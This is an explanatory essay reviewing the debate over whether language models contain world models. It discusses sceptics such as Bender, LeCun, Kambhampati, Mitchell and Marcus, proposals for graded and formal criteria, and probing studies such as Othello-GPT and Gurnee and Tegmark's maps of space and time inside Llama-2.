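Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptics their best-known phrase in the title of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They write that a language model stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They also say that its text isn't grounded in communicative intent, "any model of the world" or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do this.

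That language models don't share thoughts with anyone is a decent reason to deny them communicative intent, but it has no obvious bearing on whether they have a model of the world. Othello-GPT doesn't share thoughts with anyone either, yet it represents the state of the board internally. The denial of a world model is the one part of the stochastic parrots argument that probes and interventions can test, and Othello-GPT is a counterexample to it as a general claim about next-token predictors.

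Goldstein and Levinstein take the argument to be about function, with the model's internal states unable to represent the world because training did not select them for that. They reply, much as Sutskever would, that representing the world may be a means to predicting words, so training that rewards good predictions also selects for such representations. They add that the argument would also imply that people can't represent the world, since people learn from statistical patterns too. They also cite abilities that nobody trained for directly, such as picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but this is weaker support because it doesn't show what mechanism produces the ability.

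Other defenders are less sure that next-token prediction alone can give internal states the function of representing things outside language. Millière and Buckner grant that it looks like a poor way to do so, but they point to an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can do it, because raters reward factual accuracy. If that is right, a pretrained network and the chatbot built on it could have very similar activations and still differ in whether they represent the world at all. That distinction would be of little use to an experimenter looking for a world model.

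Bender has not softened her position. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post marking five years of the paper, Bender (2026) rejects the term "AI" and objects when critics report that she called some model "just" a stochastic parrot, since "just" implies a scale on which the model ranks low. She describes the phrase as an attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text. In a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she went further and said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". This is false if it means that correctness is unrelated to the question asked, as any test with a known guessing rate will show. It could instead mean that the system does not aim at truth, but no accuracy figure could be evidence against that claim.

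### Predicting tokens and predicting states

LeCun objects to the architecture of language models. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) condenses his 2022 position paper into two claims. The first is that language models cannot plan because they predict tokens rather than world states. The second is that the right alternative is an architecture that predicts in an abstract internal space.

1. Planning means working out what an action would lead to before taking it.
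2. This requires a representation of the current state and a way to compute the next state from a proposed action.
3. Training on next-token prediction asks for neither of these, only for the next token.
4. So a language model has nothing with which to simulate the results of its actions.

LeCun and Jacob Browning's claim about systems trained only on language is separate from the argument about machinery. It concerns the training data and is closer to Bender and Koller's argument. It would not apply to a network that predicted video one token at a time, but the argument about machinery still would.

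Dubois first replies with a definition. Let the state *s* be the text so far and the action *a* the next token. The transition function is then

*T*(*s*, *a*) = *s* followed by *a*

so that "The cat sat on the" plus "mat" gives "The cat sat on the mat". Every language model now operates inside a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense. This is correct, but it won't trouble LeCun. The only world it describes is the page, and its transition rule is one that anybody could program in a line. Dubois accepts that the transition is trivial and that everything of interest lies in how the model chooses the next token.

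His other reply is better. The network's inputs and outputs are tokens, but its internal states need not be about tokens. Othello-GPT outputs the names of squares and computes the state of the board along the way. This undermines the inference in step 4, since training can produce things that its objective doesn't specify. The example doesn't show that the network plans, though. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves on its internal board, which may only help it choose a legal next move.

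A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't solve problems in one pass that need more sequential steps than those layers allow. But Millière and Buckner note that a model can solve such problems if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. The claim that the whole system "cannot plan" is therefore too strong. Dubois cites a 2025 experiment in which Dong and colleagues found that activations on the prompt already encode general features of the whole response, though this alone doesn't show that the model uses the information to plan.

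LeCun's argument is the easiest of the four to test in principle. A researcher would have to find, inside a language model, a representation of what would happen after an action not yet taken, then edit it and see the model choose a different action. Dubois concedes that current language models cannot plan the way LeCun wants, using a model that predicts the effects of actions in an abstract space. LeCun has built a research programme on the objection and remains its best-known proponent.

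### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati attributes language models' success to "approximate retrieval". Their training data include a large share of everything people have written, so most questions resemble something in the data. A network could find a near match and adapt it, so a correct answer to a familiar sort of question is not evidence of a world model.

The word "approximate" is essential because language models differ from the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up replies in a table of every possible exchange. Millière and Buckner report that language models store some passages word for word but also produce text that was not in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is bounded. A more serious version of the argument is that models succeed by interpolation, on inputs near many training examples, and fail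 at extrapolation, where examples are few or absent. If so, a small change to a familiar problem can ruin performance. Researchers have documented many such failures. For example, models that could solve advanced mathematics problems have failed on variations of the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers.

It is hard to define how near a test case is to the training data. If one decides only after seeing the result, any success can be called interpolation and any failure extrapolation. The Othello network trained without any games that opened with C5 illustrates the problem. Othello's four opening moves are mirror images or rotations of one another, so the missing games were, in a sense, very close to the ones in training. But recognizing this similarity requires knowing how the squares are arranged, which the tokens did not show. If the similarity explains the network's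 success, then retrieval already depends on something like a board. Alternatively, the network may have learned many local rules that hold however the game began.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat memorisation and shallow shortcuts as one challenge. They argue that a memorised fact can still carry information about the world, so memorisation threatens only the stronger notions of representation, those that require robust models or reasoning. They also give an example of a network that moved from memorising answers to calculating them. In an earlier study, Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, as on a twelve-hour clock. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Only after 10,000 passes through the data did it do well on new ones too. Nanda's group found that the network had learned to place the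 numbers on a circle and add by moving around it, and that the memorised answers had then disappeared.

This result rules out the idea that prediction training can only produce a store of examples. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the network did one kind of sum and went through the same data thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on a vast range of material and can memorise some of it and generalise elsewhere.

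In 2025 Kambhampati and colleagues extended the argument to newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. According to Millière and Buckner, Kambhampati and colleagues found that the validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. This is good evidence against reading the written steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. It leaves open what the network computes while writing them, and answering that question requires examining the network's internals.

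### Shortcuts and the burden of proof

Mitchell's argument is more modest, and harder to answer for that reason. The skin-lesion classifier that learned to look for rulers is one of several examples in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Another is a language model, studied in 2019, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It did very well on the standard test, largely by checking how many words the sentences shared. In the pair "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", every content word matches, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Bender and Koller note that BERT's accuracy fell well below chance on examples designed to defeat this trick. Mitchell also describes a program that had mastered the video game Breakout. Its play collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly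 notice.

In each case a high score came from a pattern that happened to accompany the right answer, and no one could tell this from the score. Researchers train large language models by similar means on far more data, which offers more patterns to exploit. Anyone who claims that these models have world models must therefore rule out such shortcuts, though the possibility of shortcuts doesn't show that world models are absent.

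The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar argument from models' failures. His favourite example is chess: general-purpose chatbots have recited the rules correctly and then broken them in play, which he takes to show that they keep no stable model of the board. He has held this view since at least 2018, when he said, in a remark quoted by Bender and Koller, that the language systems of that time were "a really long way from truly understanding running prose". The chess example is sound evidence about those chatbots, but it doesn't generalise to all networks trained to predict text. Karvonen's network, which learned only from game transcripts, almost never broke the rules. Toshniwal and colleagues' network broke them less often the more games it had seen, so illegal moves may simply result from too little training.

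A failed test can mislead about a model's abilities, just as a high score can. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which transformers almost completely failed to build sentence structures that were absent from their training, such as deeper nesting of phrases. Later researchers found that much of the trouble came from accidental features of how the test encoded its answers. When they removed these features without changing the meaning, the models improved significantly. People also reason worse when the content of a problem conflicts with its logic, but that doesn't mean they can't reason.

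A better response is to design training data in which the shortcut and the real rule agree, then test where they differ. Millière and Buckner report one such experiment on grammar. Researchers trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject, so "agree with the nearest noun" would have worked every time. The models still got agreement right when many words separated the subject from the verb. This result meets Mitchell's demand for that one ability, but it concerns the structure of English and gives little evidence about whether models represent the world that English describes.

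Nanda's linear probes impressed Mitchell, but in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, from early 2025, she concludes that there is still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. She grants that these systems are much less brittle than their predecessors. She guesses that people have to form compact models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, and that machines may need similar constraints before they do the same.

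Goldstein and Levinstein have moved a little towards her. Their 2026 version adds a passage on negative results, including evidence that models of GPT-4o's generation fail on simple variants of a logic puzzle about who knows what. They say they aim to clarify the debate, not settle it. They also suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but extremely complex and sensitive to context. That could be true, but like Bender and Koller's remark about translation, it is very hard to disprove, because it allows a representation to be present even when the model fails.

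### Doubting the comparison with people

LeCun and Mitchell both assume that humans have world models and ask whether machines do. The psychologist Elan Barenholtz rejects that assumption. In *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, he argues that a language model stores no model of the world and produces one word at a time, feeding each back in to get the next, and that brains work in a similar way. He holds that the brain's job is to produce useful behaviour, and he quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that "the world is its own best model". If the senses supply enough information to reconstruct the world, he asks, why would the brain build a model first instead of using that information to guide behaviour directly?

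If Barenholtz is right, a lack of world models would not separate machines from people, and much of the dispute would no longer matter. But experiments have answered his question about the stand-in in at least one case. The list of moves in an Othello game contains everything needed to find the next legal move. Othello-GPT could have worked directly from that list, but it learned an intermediate representation of the board and came to depend on it. The chess network of Toshniwal and colleagues fits Barenholtz's account better, since it seems to have kept going back to its input.

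### What the sceptics would accept

Leaving aside Bender's claim about meaning, sceptics who want evidence ask for more than an internal representation that researchers can decode and edit to change the model's output. They also want the model to keep working in new situations, and the representation to be abstract enough that it isn't tied to one version of the task. Mitchell adds that the representation should be easy for the system to use. For these sceptics, researchers must also rule out simpler explanations, such as memorised examples and word overlap.

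It is reasonable to require that a model handle new situations, but this requirement is easy to apply unfairly. Mitchell suggests that Othello-GPT could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. That is true, but its vocabulary has one token for each playable square of the ordinary board, so a move on one of the extra squares cannot even be given to it as input. A fair test changes the situation in a way that the system's input can represent, as the researchers did with the Breakout paddle.

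Excluding simpler explanations is harder still, because the two sides judge simplicity differently. Sceptics consider shortcuts and recall simpler because networks are already known to use them. People persuaded by Sutskever's argument about compression look for the shortest description, so they prefer an explanation based on a few rules applied to a board over one that needs thousands of special cases.

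## The case for graded criteria instead of a yes or no

Suppose a network holds an accurate record of where every large city is but nothing about how anything changes. It can have a world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which only requires it to represent a state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also requires dynamics, the rules by which the state changes, so the network has no world model under that definition.

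The term has spread well beyond these two uses. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that it still has no universally accepted definition. People apply it to programs that generate realistic video without representing actions, to language models, and to simulators used in medicine and climate science. Some researchers therefore decline to say whether language models have world models until someone specifies which questions the world model should help answer or which tests it should pass.

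### Four models of the solar system

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, places models on a scale according to the questions a user can answer with them. In his recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) uses the solar system as the example. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* summarises a blog post in which he describes the same scale and puts a look-up table at the bottom.

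The look-up table is a list of stored answers. It is no help with a question that nobody thought to include.

A map showing the planets' sizes and distances lets a user work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, or how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot, though nobody wrote those answers down. But it doesn't show where the planets will be in three weeks.

An orrery is a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets around the Sun in their correct relative positions. A user can turn the crank to find out when the planets will next line up, or how long after today's eclipse the next one will come. But the orbits are built into the gears, so to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, the user would have to rebuild the orrery with orbits calculated somewhere else.

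A simulator calculates the motion of each body from the forces acting on it, so a user can remove Mars or make the Sun five per cent heavier and see what happens. It needs much more computation, and the user has to specify the starting conditions in detail.

The scale also takes account of how much work the user must do. Someone who knows the laws of planetary motion could predict an eclipse from a map and a date, but most of the prediction would come from the person. Mitchell points out that nobody understands well what acts as the user when the model is inside a brain or a machine. In Othello-GPT, the later layers do at least part of the user's work by turning the board into a list of legal moves.

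Andreas places language models somewhere between maps and orreries, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. One reason is that when researchers edit a model so that it names Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, the model's record of Google doesn't change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the map as it was. Mitchell places language models similarly. She counts the geography in word vectors as map-like and the tracking of who is doing what in a story as orrery-like, and she knew of little evidence for anything like a simulator. These judgements date from 2024 and early 2025.

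A big enough look-up table could list the date of every eclipse for the next thousand years, so correct answers don't establish a model's place on Andreas's scale unless some of the questions are ones nobody prepared for. Graded schemes also start at different points. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) has three levels, called Predictor, Simulator and Evolver. A Predictor models regularities in its data, which is close to what sceptics mean by surface statistics, so a system could reach the first level without meeting any of their objections. An Evolver revises its model as new evidence comes in. Andreas's scale has no level for this kind of revision, without which a simulator that had the wrong law of gravity would never correct it.

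### A definition an experimenter can check

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg ask what is inside the network, whatever questions it can answer. They describe any network as the later part of a chain:

*world W → input X → internal activations Z → output Y*

An observation function *α* turns the world into input. The first part of the network, *f₁*, turns the input into activations, and the rest, *f₂*, turns the activations into output. In the opening example, the world is a living room, the observation function is a camera, and the network steers a robot vacuum cleaner.

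The world model *M* is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two ways to arrive at it. One can describe the world directly, with a function *φ*, or read the description from the activations, with a function *g*. The activations contain a world model if both give the same result:

*φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))*

for every state *w* of the world. For the robot, this means that the position read from the network matches its real position in the room.

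Both *φ* and *g* must be simple. Otherwise one could apply an elaborate function to any network's activations and call the result a model. In practice *g* is often a linear probe. Simplicity is harder to define for *φ*, because nobody can write down a living room as a mathematical object. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept descriptions that a person can reasonably understand, and admit that this class is vague.

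Their worked example is the network that OpenAI trained on Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable.

| Part of the definition | In the review network |
|---|---|
| World *W* | People writing reviews, including their feelings |
| Observation *α* | The writing and collecting of reviews |
| Input *X* | The text of a review |
| Activations *Z* | The values of the network's neurons |
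| Output *Y* | The next character |
| World model *M* | The writer's sentiment |
| Direct description *φ* | Labels given by human raters |
| Reading function *g* | The value of one neuron |

The neuron meets the basic definition because its value agreed well with the labels, and it was a state-of-the-art predictor of sentiment at the time. However, a rater who sees only the review would label an insincere rave as positive, and the neuron's value would also be positive. The agreement therefore concerns the sentiment a text expresses, and calling this a model of the writer's state of mind requires a further inference.

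### Ruling out trivial cases

The basic definition is too broad. The tic-tac-toe program that looks up the position for each sequence of moves would satisfy it, if the retrieved position counts as the program's internal state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude such cases.

They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. The tic-tac-toe program fails this test. Suppose its input has a number for each combination of turn and square. The number is 1 if a player took that square on that turn and 0 otherwise. Crosses go first, so adding up the centre square's numbers for turns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 shows whether the centre holds a cross. With sums like this, a linear probe on the input could recover the whole board. No such sum gives the colours in Othello, because later moves turn discs over.

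Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't apply this condition to the sentiment neuron, and the result depends on which function of the input the neuron is compared with. Since *g* reads a single neuron, the matching function would read a single character of the input. No single character shows whether a reviewer is happy, so the neuron passes that comparison easily. But a weighted count of words such as "great" and "refund" is also simple, and it would classify many reviews correctly. To pass that comparison, the neuron has to classify phrases such as "not great" more accurately than the count does.

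Input often contains more information than it appears to. For example, a linear model can roughly recover some geography from counts of which words occur together. The mathematician Floris Takens showed that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive observations are enough to reconstruct a system whose state has *n* numbers. The state of a swinging pendulum has two numbers, its position and its velocity, so five positions measured at regular intervals are enough. Suppose a network sees only these positions. If velocity can then be decoded from the network's internal state, the network may have done little more than store its last few inputs.

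A network may fail to extract information that its input contains. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested networks built to predict how simulated physical systems respond to actions, and those that received only images had trouble recovering velocity.

A world model is "emergent" in this vocabulary if no equally simple function could read it from the network's output, regardless of whether it appeared suddenly during training. The condition excludes world models that the task forces on the network. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative fails, as does a chess network trained to output the full position, because the output already contains the sentiment or the position. The Amazon network outputs probabilities for the next character. After "I bought this for my d", those probabilities reveal very little about whether the writer is pleased, so the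 sentiment neuron should pass.

The "causal" condition requires the world model to determine some aspect of the output. Human raters judged the network's text to be negative when the OpenAI researchers held the sentiment neuron at zero, and positive when they held it at one. The neuron therefore meets the condition, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention a later study, with unclear results, that questioned its role in prediction.

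A world model is "causally complete" if it determines the network's entire output. The sentiment neuron isn't, because knowing that a reviewer is pleased isn't enough to predict the next letter. The network that learned modular addition is a better candidate, because the right answer depends only on the numbers to be added. Othello-GPT probably doesn't qualify, because it uses shortcuts late in the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will ever find a complete world model inside ChatGPT.

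Finally, a world model is "local" if it works only for some states of the world. The sentiment neuron, for example, may be meaningful for product reviews but not for recipes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If so, anyone who claims that a chatbot has a world model should list the domains where that world model works.

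Whether a language model counts as having a local world model also depends on the accuracy one accepts. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas had language models read instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, then trained a linear probe to read what each beaker contained. According to Andreas, the probe was right about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that no beaker ever changed. On a text adventure game, the probe reached 95% to 97%. Other researchers later got most of the way to the probe's accuracy on the beakers by tracking little more than whether each one had been emptied. Andreas accepts that the models probably combine surface cues with some deeper tracking of the situation.

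The equations in the definition are exact, but real networks satisfy them only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set no threshold for how close the match must be. They regard accuracy well above chance as reasonable evidence that a network does more than memorise, and say that if the match is partial, the network may also be using heuristics alongside a world model.

### Resemblance that does some work

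Philosophers have approached the same problem through structural correspondence, which pairs internal states with external things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, place cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. The pattern of joint activity therefore preserves the pattern of distances between locations, even though joint activity and distance are different relations.

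Such correspondences are too easy to find. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of neurons, which differ slightly in colour. With enough ingenuity, one could pair them with objects in the environment so that their shades mirrored some relation among those objects. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the shades represent nothing. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (Shea, 2014) argues that a correspondence can help determine what a representation is about only if the system uses it.

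Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides the requirement of use into two conditions. Later processing must respond to the internal relations, and the system's success must depend on how closely those relations match the outside ones. The first condition is not enough by itself. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, their match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

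Some evidence from language models supports the first part. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who identified a vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism, but the model seems to respond to a consistent relation between its internal states.

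The second part is harder to establish because the relation might match the way people use the words rather than the countries and their capitals. People mostly write true things about capitals, so the two structures look alike. Williams proposes testing cases where they probably differ. For instance, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". An experimenter could shift the model's internal geometry towards the real capitals in one run and towards the word statistics in another, then see which change improved the model's performance more.

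What counts as helping depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. "Warsaw" would still be the most probable next word, so a network trained only on prediction would still succeed at its task by giving that answer, while a chatbot also trained on human ratings of accuracy would fail at part of its task. Williams therefore wants experimenters to score the first kind of model on probable answers and the second on true ones.

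This proposal turns the sceptics' demand that researchers rule out simpler explanations into a specific test. It also goes beyond the causal condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Changing the output by editing an internal structure shows that the structure matters, and the proposed comparison would also show which outside structure it has to match. Millière and Buckner include the same requirement in their minimal notion of a world model. They think Othello-GPT meets it, but consider the case for real-world structures in actual language models more controversial.

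Passing this test would not show that a network has a mind. Morgan (2013) argues in *Representations gone mental* that structural representations also occur in plants.

### Six standards of evidence

Researchers on the different sides have relied on six main standards:

1. **Decodable.** A simple probe can read the state from the activations, including on inputs that the experimenter did not use to train the probe.
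2. **Learned.** An equally simple probe cannot read the state from the raw input, or from the activations of an untrained network.
3. **Emergent.** An equally simple probe cannot read the state from the output, so the task did not force the network to represent it.
4. **Causally used.** Editing the represented state changes the output to fit the new state. The evidence is stronger if edits based on a rival structure, such as word statistics, work less well.
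5. **Consistent across histories.** The network treats two input sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and distinguishes sequences that lead to different states.
6. **Transferable to new tasks.** The network can use the representation for a task it was not trained on, or when conditions change.

A network doesn't have to pass these standards in order. The chess network that outputs full positions fails the third but could still pass the fourth. Accuracy on the training task is not on the list because it is weak evidence that a network meets any of the standards. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* reports that, in the experiments on simulated physical systems, good control of a system revealed little about how well a network had learned the system's dynamics.

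Supporters of world models have mostly used the first four standards, and a record of the present state can meet all four. Critics have put more weight on the last two. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan but did far worse when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. An ordinary test of its directions would not have revealed the problem.

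### Whether the bar is too low

One objection to graded criteria is that the lower grades let supporters of world models win too easily. If a decodable state that affects the output is enough, then a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a product review qualifies. Someone can then claim that language models have world models, and people will assume this means the models can predict the results of their actions. Millière and Buckner raise a related doubt when they ask whether the criteria should also require coherence or planning.

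Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede that their criteria are "relatively weak". They wanted a minimal definition that was still interesting, and they deliberately left out the ability to simulate the results of actions. They name a joint model of states, actions and results as an important extension. A network with only a map, on Andreas's scale, could meet all their conditions.

This is a good defence of the definition as a tool for experiments. The definition also helps show which sceptics' objections a given result addresses. A language model that passed every test Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose would count against the claim by Bender and colleagues that such systems have no model of the world, but it would not address LeCun's objection about planning.

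## Whether maps and timelines are learned or already in the text

The evidence from Othello and chess comes from networks trained only on moves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal world model, a map of the Earth, in general-purpose language models. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and trained linear probes to read a location or a date from the activations. The probes worked well. But people tend to write about neighbouring places together, so counting how often place names appear together also produces a rough map, and critics asked what the language model had added.

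### Six lists of names

For each name, Gurnee and Tegmark saved the residual stream at the last token in every layer. If the rows of *A* hold these activations and the rows of *Y* hold the true coordinates or dates, the probe is the matrix *W* that minimises

*‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²*

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large values of the probe's weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training names. Memorisation is a real risk because the largest model supplies 8,192 numbers per name. The table shows R² on new names, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always giving the average. The linear probes were applied 60% of the way through three sizes of Llama-2, named for their 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

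| List | Names | Example | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Canary Islands | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | Dante Alighieri | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
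| New York Times headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | – | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Llama-2 beat the Pythia models by a wide margin, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to its much larger training set (2 trillion tokens against 300 billion). They had expected the poor results for New York because most of the places on that list are obscure. A probe with a hidden layer did little better than a linear one (0.926 against 0.911 for world places in the largest model) and sometimes did worse. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

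### A map or a list of countries

A probe can predict locations well even if the model has no internal map. Suppose a model's activations have a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Peru", and nothing that relates one country to another. The probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude, which would place every town at the latitude of its country's centre. The probe would then have learned the geography from its training labels, and the model would represent only which country each town is in.

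Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves. To test it, they removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and then used the probe to predict the locations of towns there. They measured the error for each town as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, removing a country raised the error for world places from 0.071 to 0.164. Removing a borough raised the error for New York from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to random guessing. Removing a century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, although the probe had still trained on the centuries on either side.

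The probe tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross borders, which might include "in the tropics", could produce the same result.

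Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used a handful of examples to define an axis in a model's output vectors, then ranked other texts by their position along it. They recovered meaningful orderings in time and space without training a probe. Because this method uses fewer labels, they are less likely to have supplied all the geometry, but the model could still have got it from word associations.

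### Neurons for place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found several that tracked location or date quite well by themselves. One neuron in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model prompts about a song, a film and a book, each ending "was written in 19", and fixed this neuron at different values. Doing so could change the predicted decade in all three cases. For comparison, they ran the same test on nine other neurons from that layer.

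They then set neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the words it now predicted worst. For one of the space neurons, the list included "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". The list for the time neuron is less clear, since only two of its ten entries are digits in a year and most of the rest come from the names of songs and albums. Knowing the period may help the model predict a title, but the neuron may also have more to do with pop music than with dates.

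Gurnee announced the work as "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2", in a post reprinted in New Savanna's *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023). The paper claims less, calling the representations "basic ingredients" of a world model and only conjecturing that they underlie a fuller causal model used for prediction.

### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus answered within days in *Muddles about Models*. He accepted the results but denied that they showed a model of anything, because something can correlate with location without representing it. He pointed out that the published map put many North American cities in the Atlantic.

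Marcus also relayed a test from Ernie Davis, his co-author on *Rebooting AI*. The test is to ask the language model for the distance between a city that the probe wrongly puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly. If the answer fits the first city's true location, Davis argued, the model isn't using the map. He was willing to bet at very long odds that the model wasn't using it.

The question is a good one, but this test could not settle it, because the probe might have misplaced the city. A single linear probe has to fit places all over the world at once, and the model could represent the city's position correctly in a form that the probe decodes poorly. The same applies to Davis's complaint that the map's longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees without joining up, since Gurnee and Tegmark's labels impose that scale. A better test would change the model's internal representation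 of the city's position and then ask the model for the distance.

Marcus also objected that the finding was old. He wrote that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas.

### A map from counting words

The earliest study he cited was Louwerse and Zwaan's *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009). They measured how similar the contexts of the 50 largest US cities were in newspaper text, then used multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together, to position the cities. The positions correlated with the cities' real latitudes and longitudes. They got the same result from a simpler count of which words occur together.

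Invented counts for four cities can show how this works. Suppose newspapers mention Seattle, San Diego, Houston and Minneapolis equally often, and these are the numbers of articles that mention both cities in each pair.

| | San Diego | Houston | Minneapolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| San Diego | – | 40 | 20 |
| Houston | – | – | 80 |

To turn counts into distances, assume that each extra unit of distance halves the number of joint mentions, starting from 640:

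*distance = log₂(640 / count)*

A count of 80 then means 3 units, 40 means 4 and 20 means 5. San Diego can go at (0, 0) and Seattle, 3 units away, at (0, 3). Houston is 4 units from San Diego and 5 from Seattle. Because 3² + 4² = 5², the three cities form a right angle at San Diego, so Houston goes at (4, 0). Minneapolis is 3 units from Houston, 4 from Seattle and 5 from San Diego, and only (4, 3) fits. The four cities form a rectangle, with Seattle and Minneapolis at the top and San Diego and Houston at the bottom. On a real map the short sides are about 1,700 km and the long sides 2,100 to 2,250 km, so the proportions are nearly right.

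The counts fix the layout's shape but not its orientation. Houston would fit just as well at (−4, 0), which gives a mirror image, and so would a rotation of the whole layout. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) reports the same ambiguity in real text, where linguistic data could not distinguish the true layout from one with north and south reversed. A probe gets the orientation from its labels. If Llama-2's map also came from word associations, we would expect it to have a useful relative layout but need outside information to convert positions to degrees, which is what Gurnee and Tegmark saw with their missing countries.

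Real counts are noisier, and some cities are more famous than others, so one has to divide each joint count by the count expected from the two cities' separate frequencies. The halving rule is also an assumption, though not an arbitrary one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often the names of two months, or of two historical years, occur together declines approximately exponentially as the gap between them grows.

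The method even works for fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

### Why the geometry appears

Karkada and colleagues also explain why such maps are so easy to read. They studied word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. They proved that if two words occur together at a rate that depends only on the distance between the things they name, each main component of the vectors is a wave across the map or timeline, with the longest waves first. A linear probe can add up a few of these waves to approximate latitude or a year. The months form a circle, because December is as close to January as June is to July. They found the predicted shapes in both word vectors and large language models.

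In one experiment, researchers erased every count of two months appearing together from their Wikipedia statistics, and the vectors still arranged the months in a circle. The months keep their order because they are also linked to many words that depend on the season. For example, "ski" appears more with December than with August, while "beach" appears more with August. Place names probably have similar links to crops, languages and weather. A test of the word-association account that only removed sentences mentioning two towns together would therefore leave in place other associations that relate them.

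### Word vectors against Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark knew of the earlier work and replied that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. A 2021 study had found BERT and GPT-2 no better than word vectors at predicting the coordinates of cities, but the largest model it tested was far smaller than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own lists.

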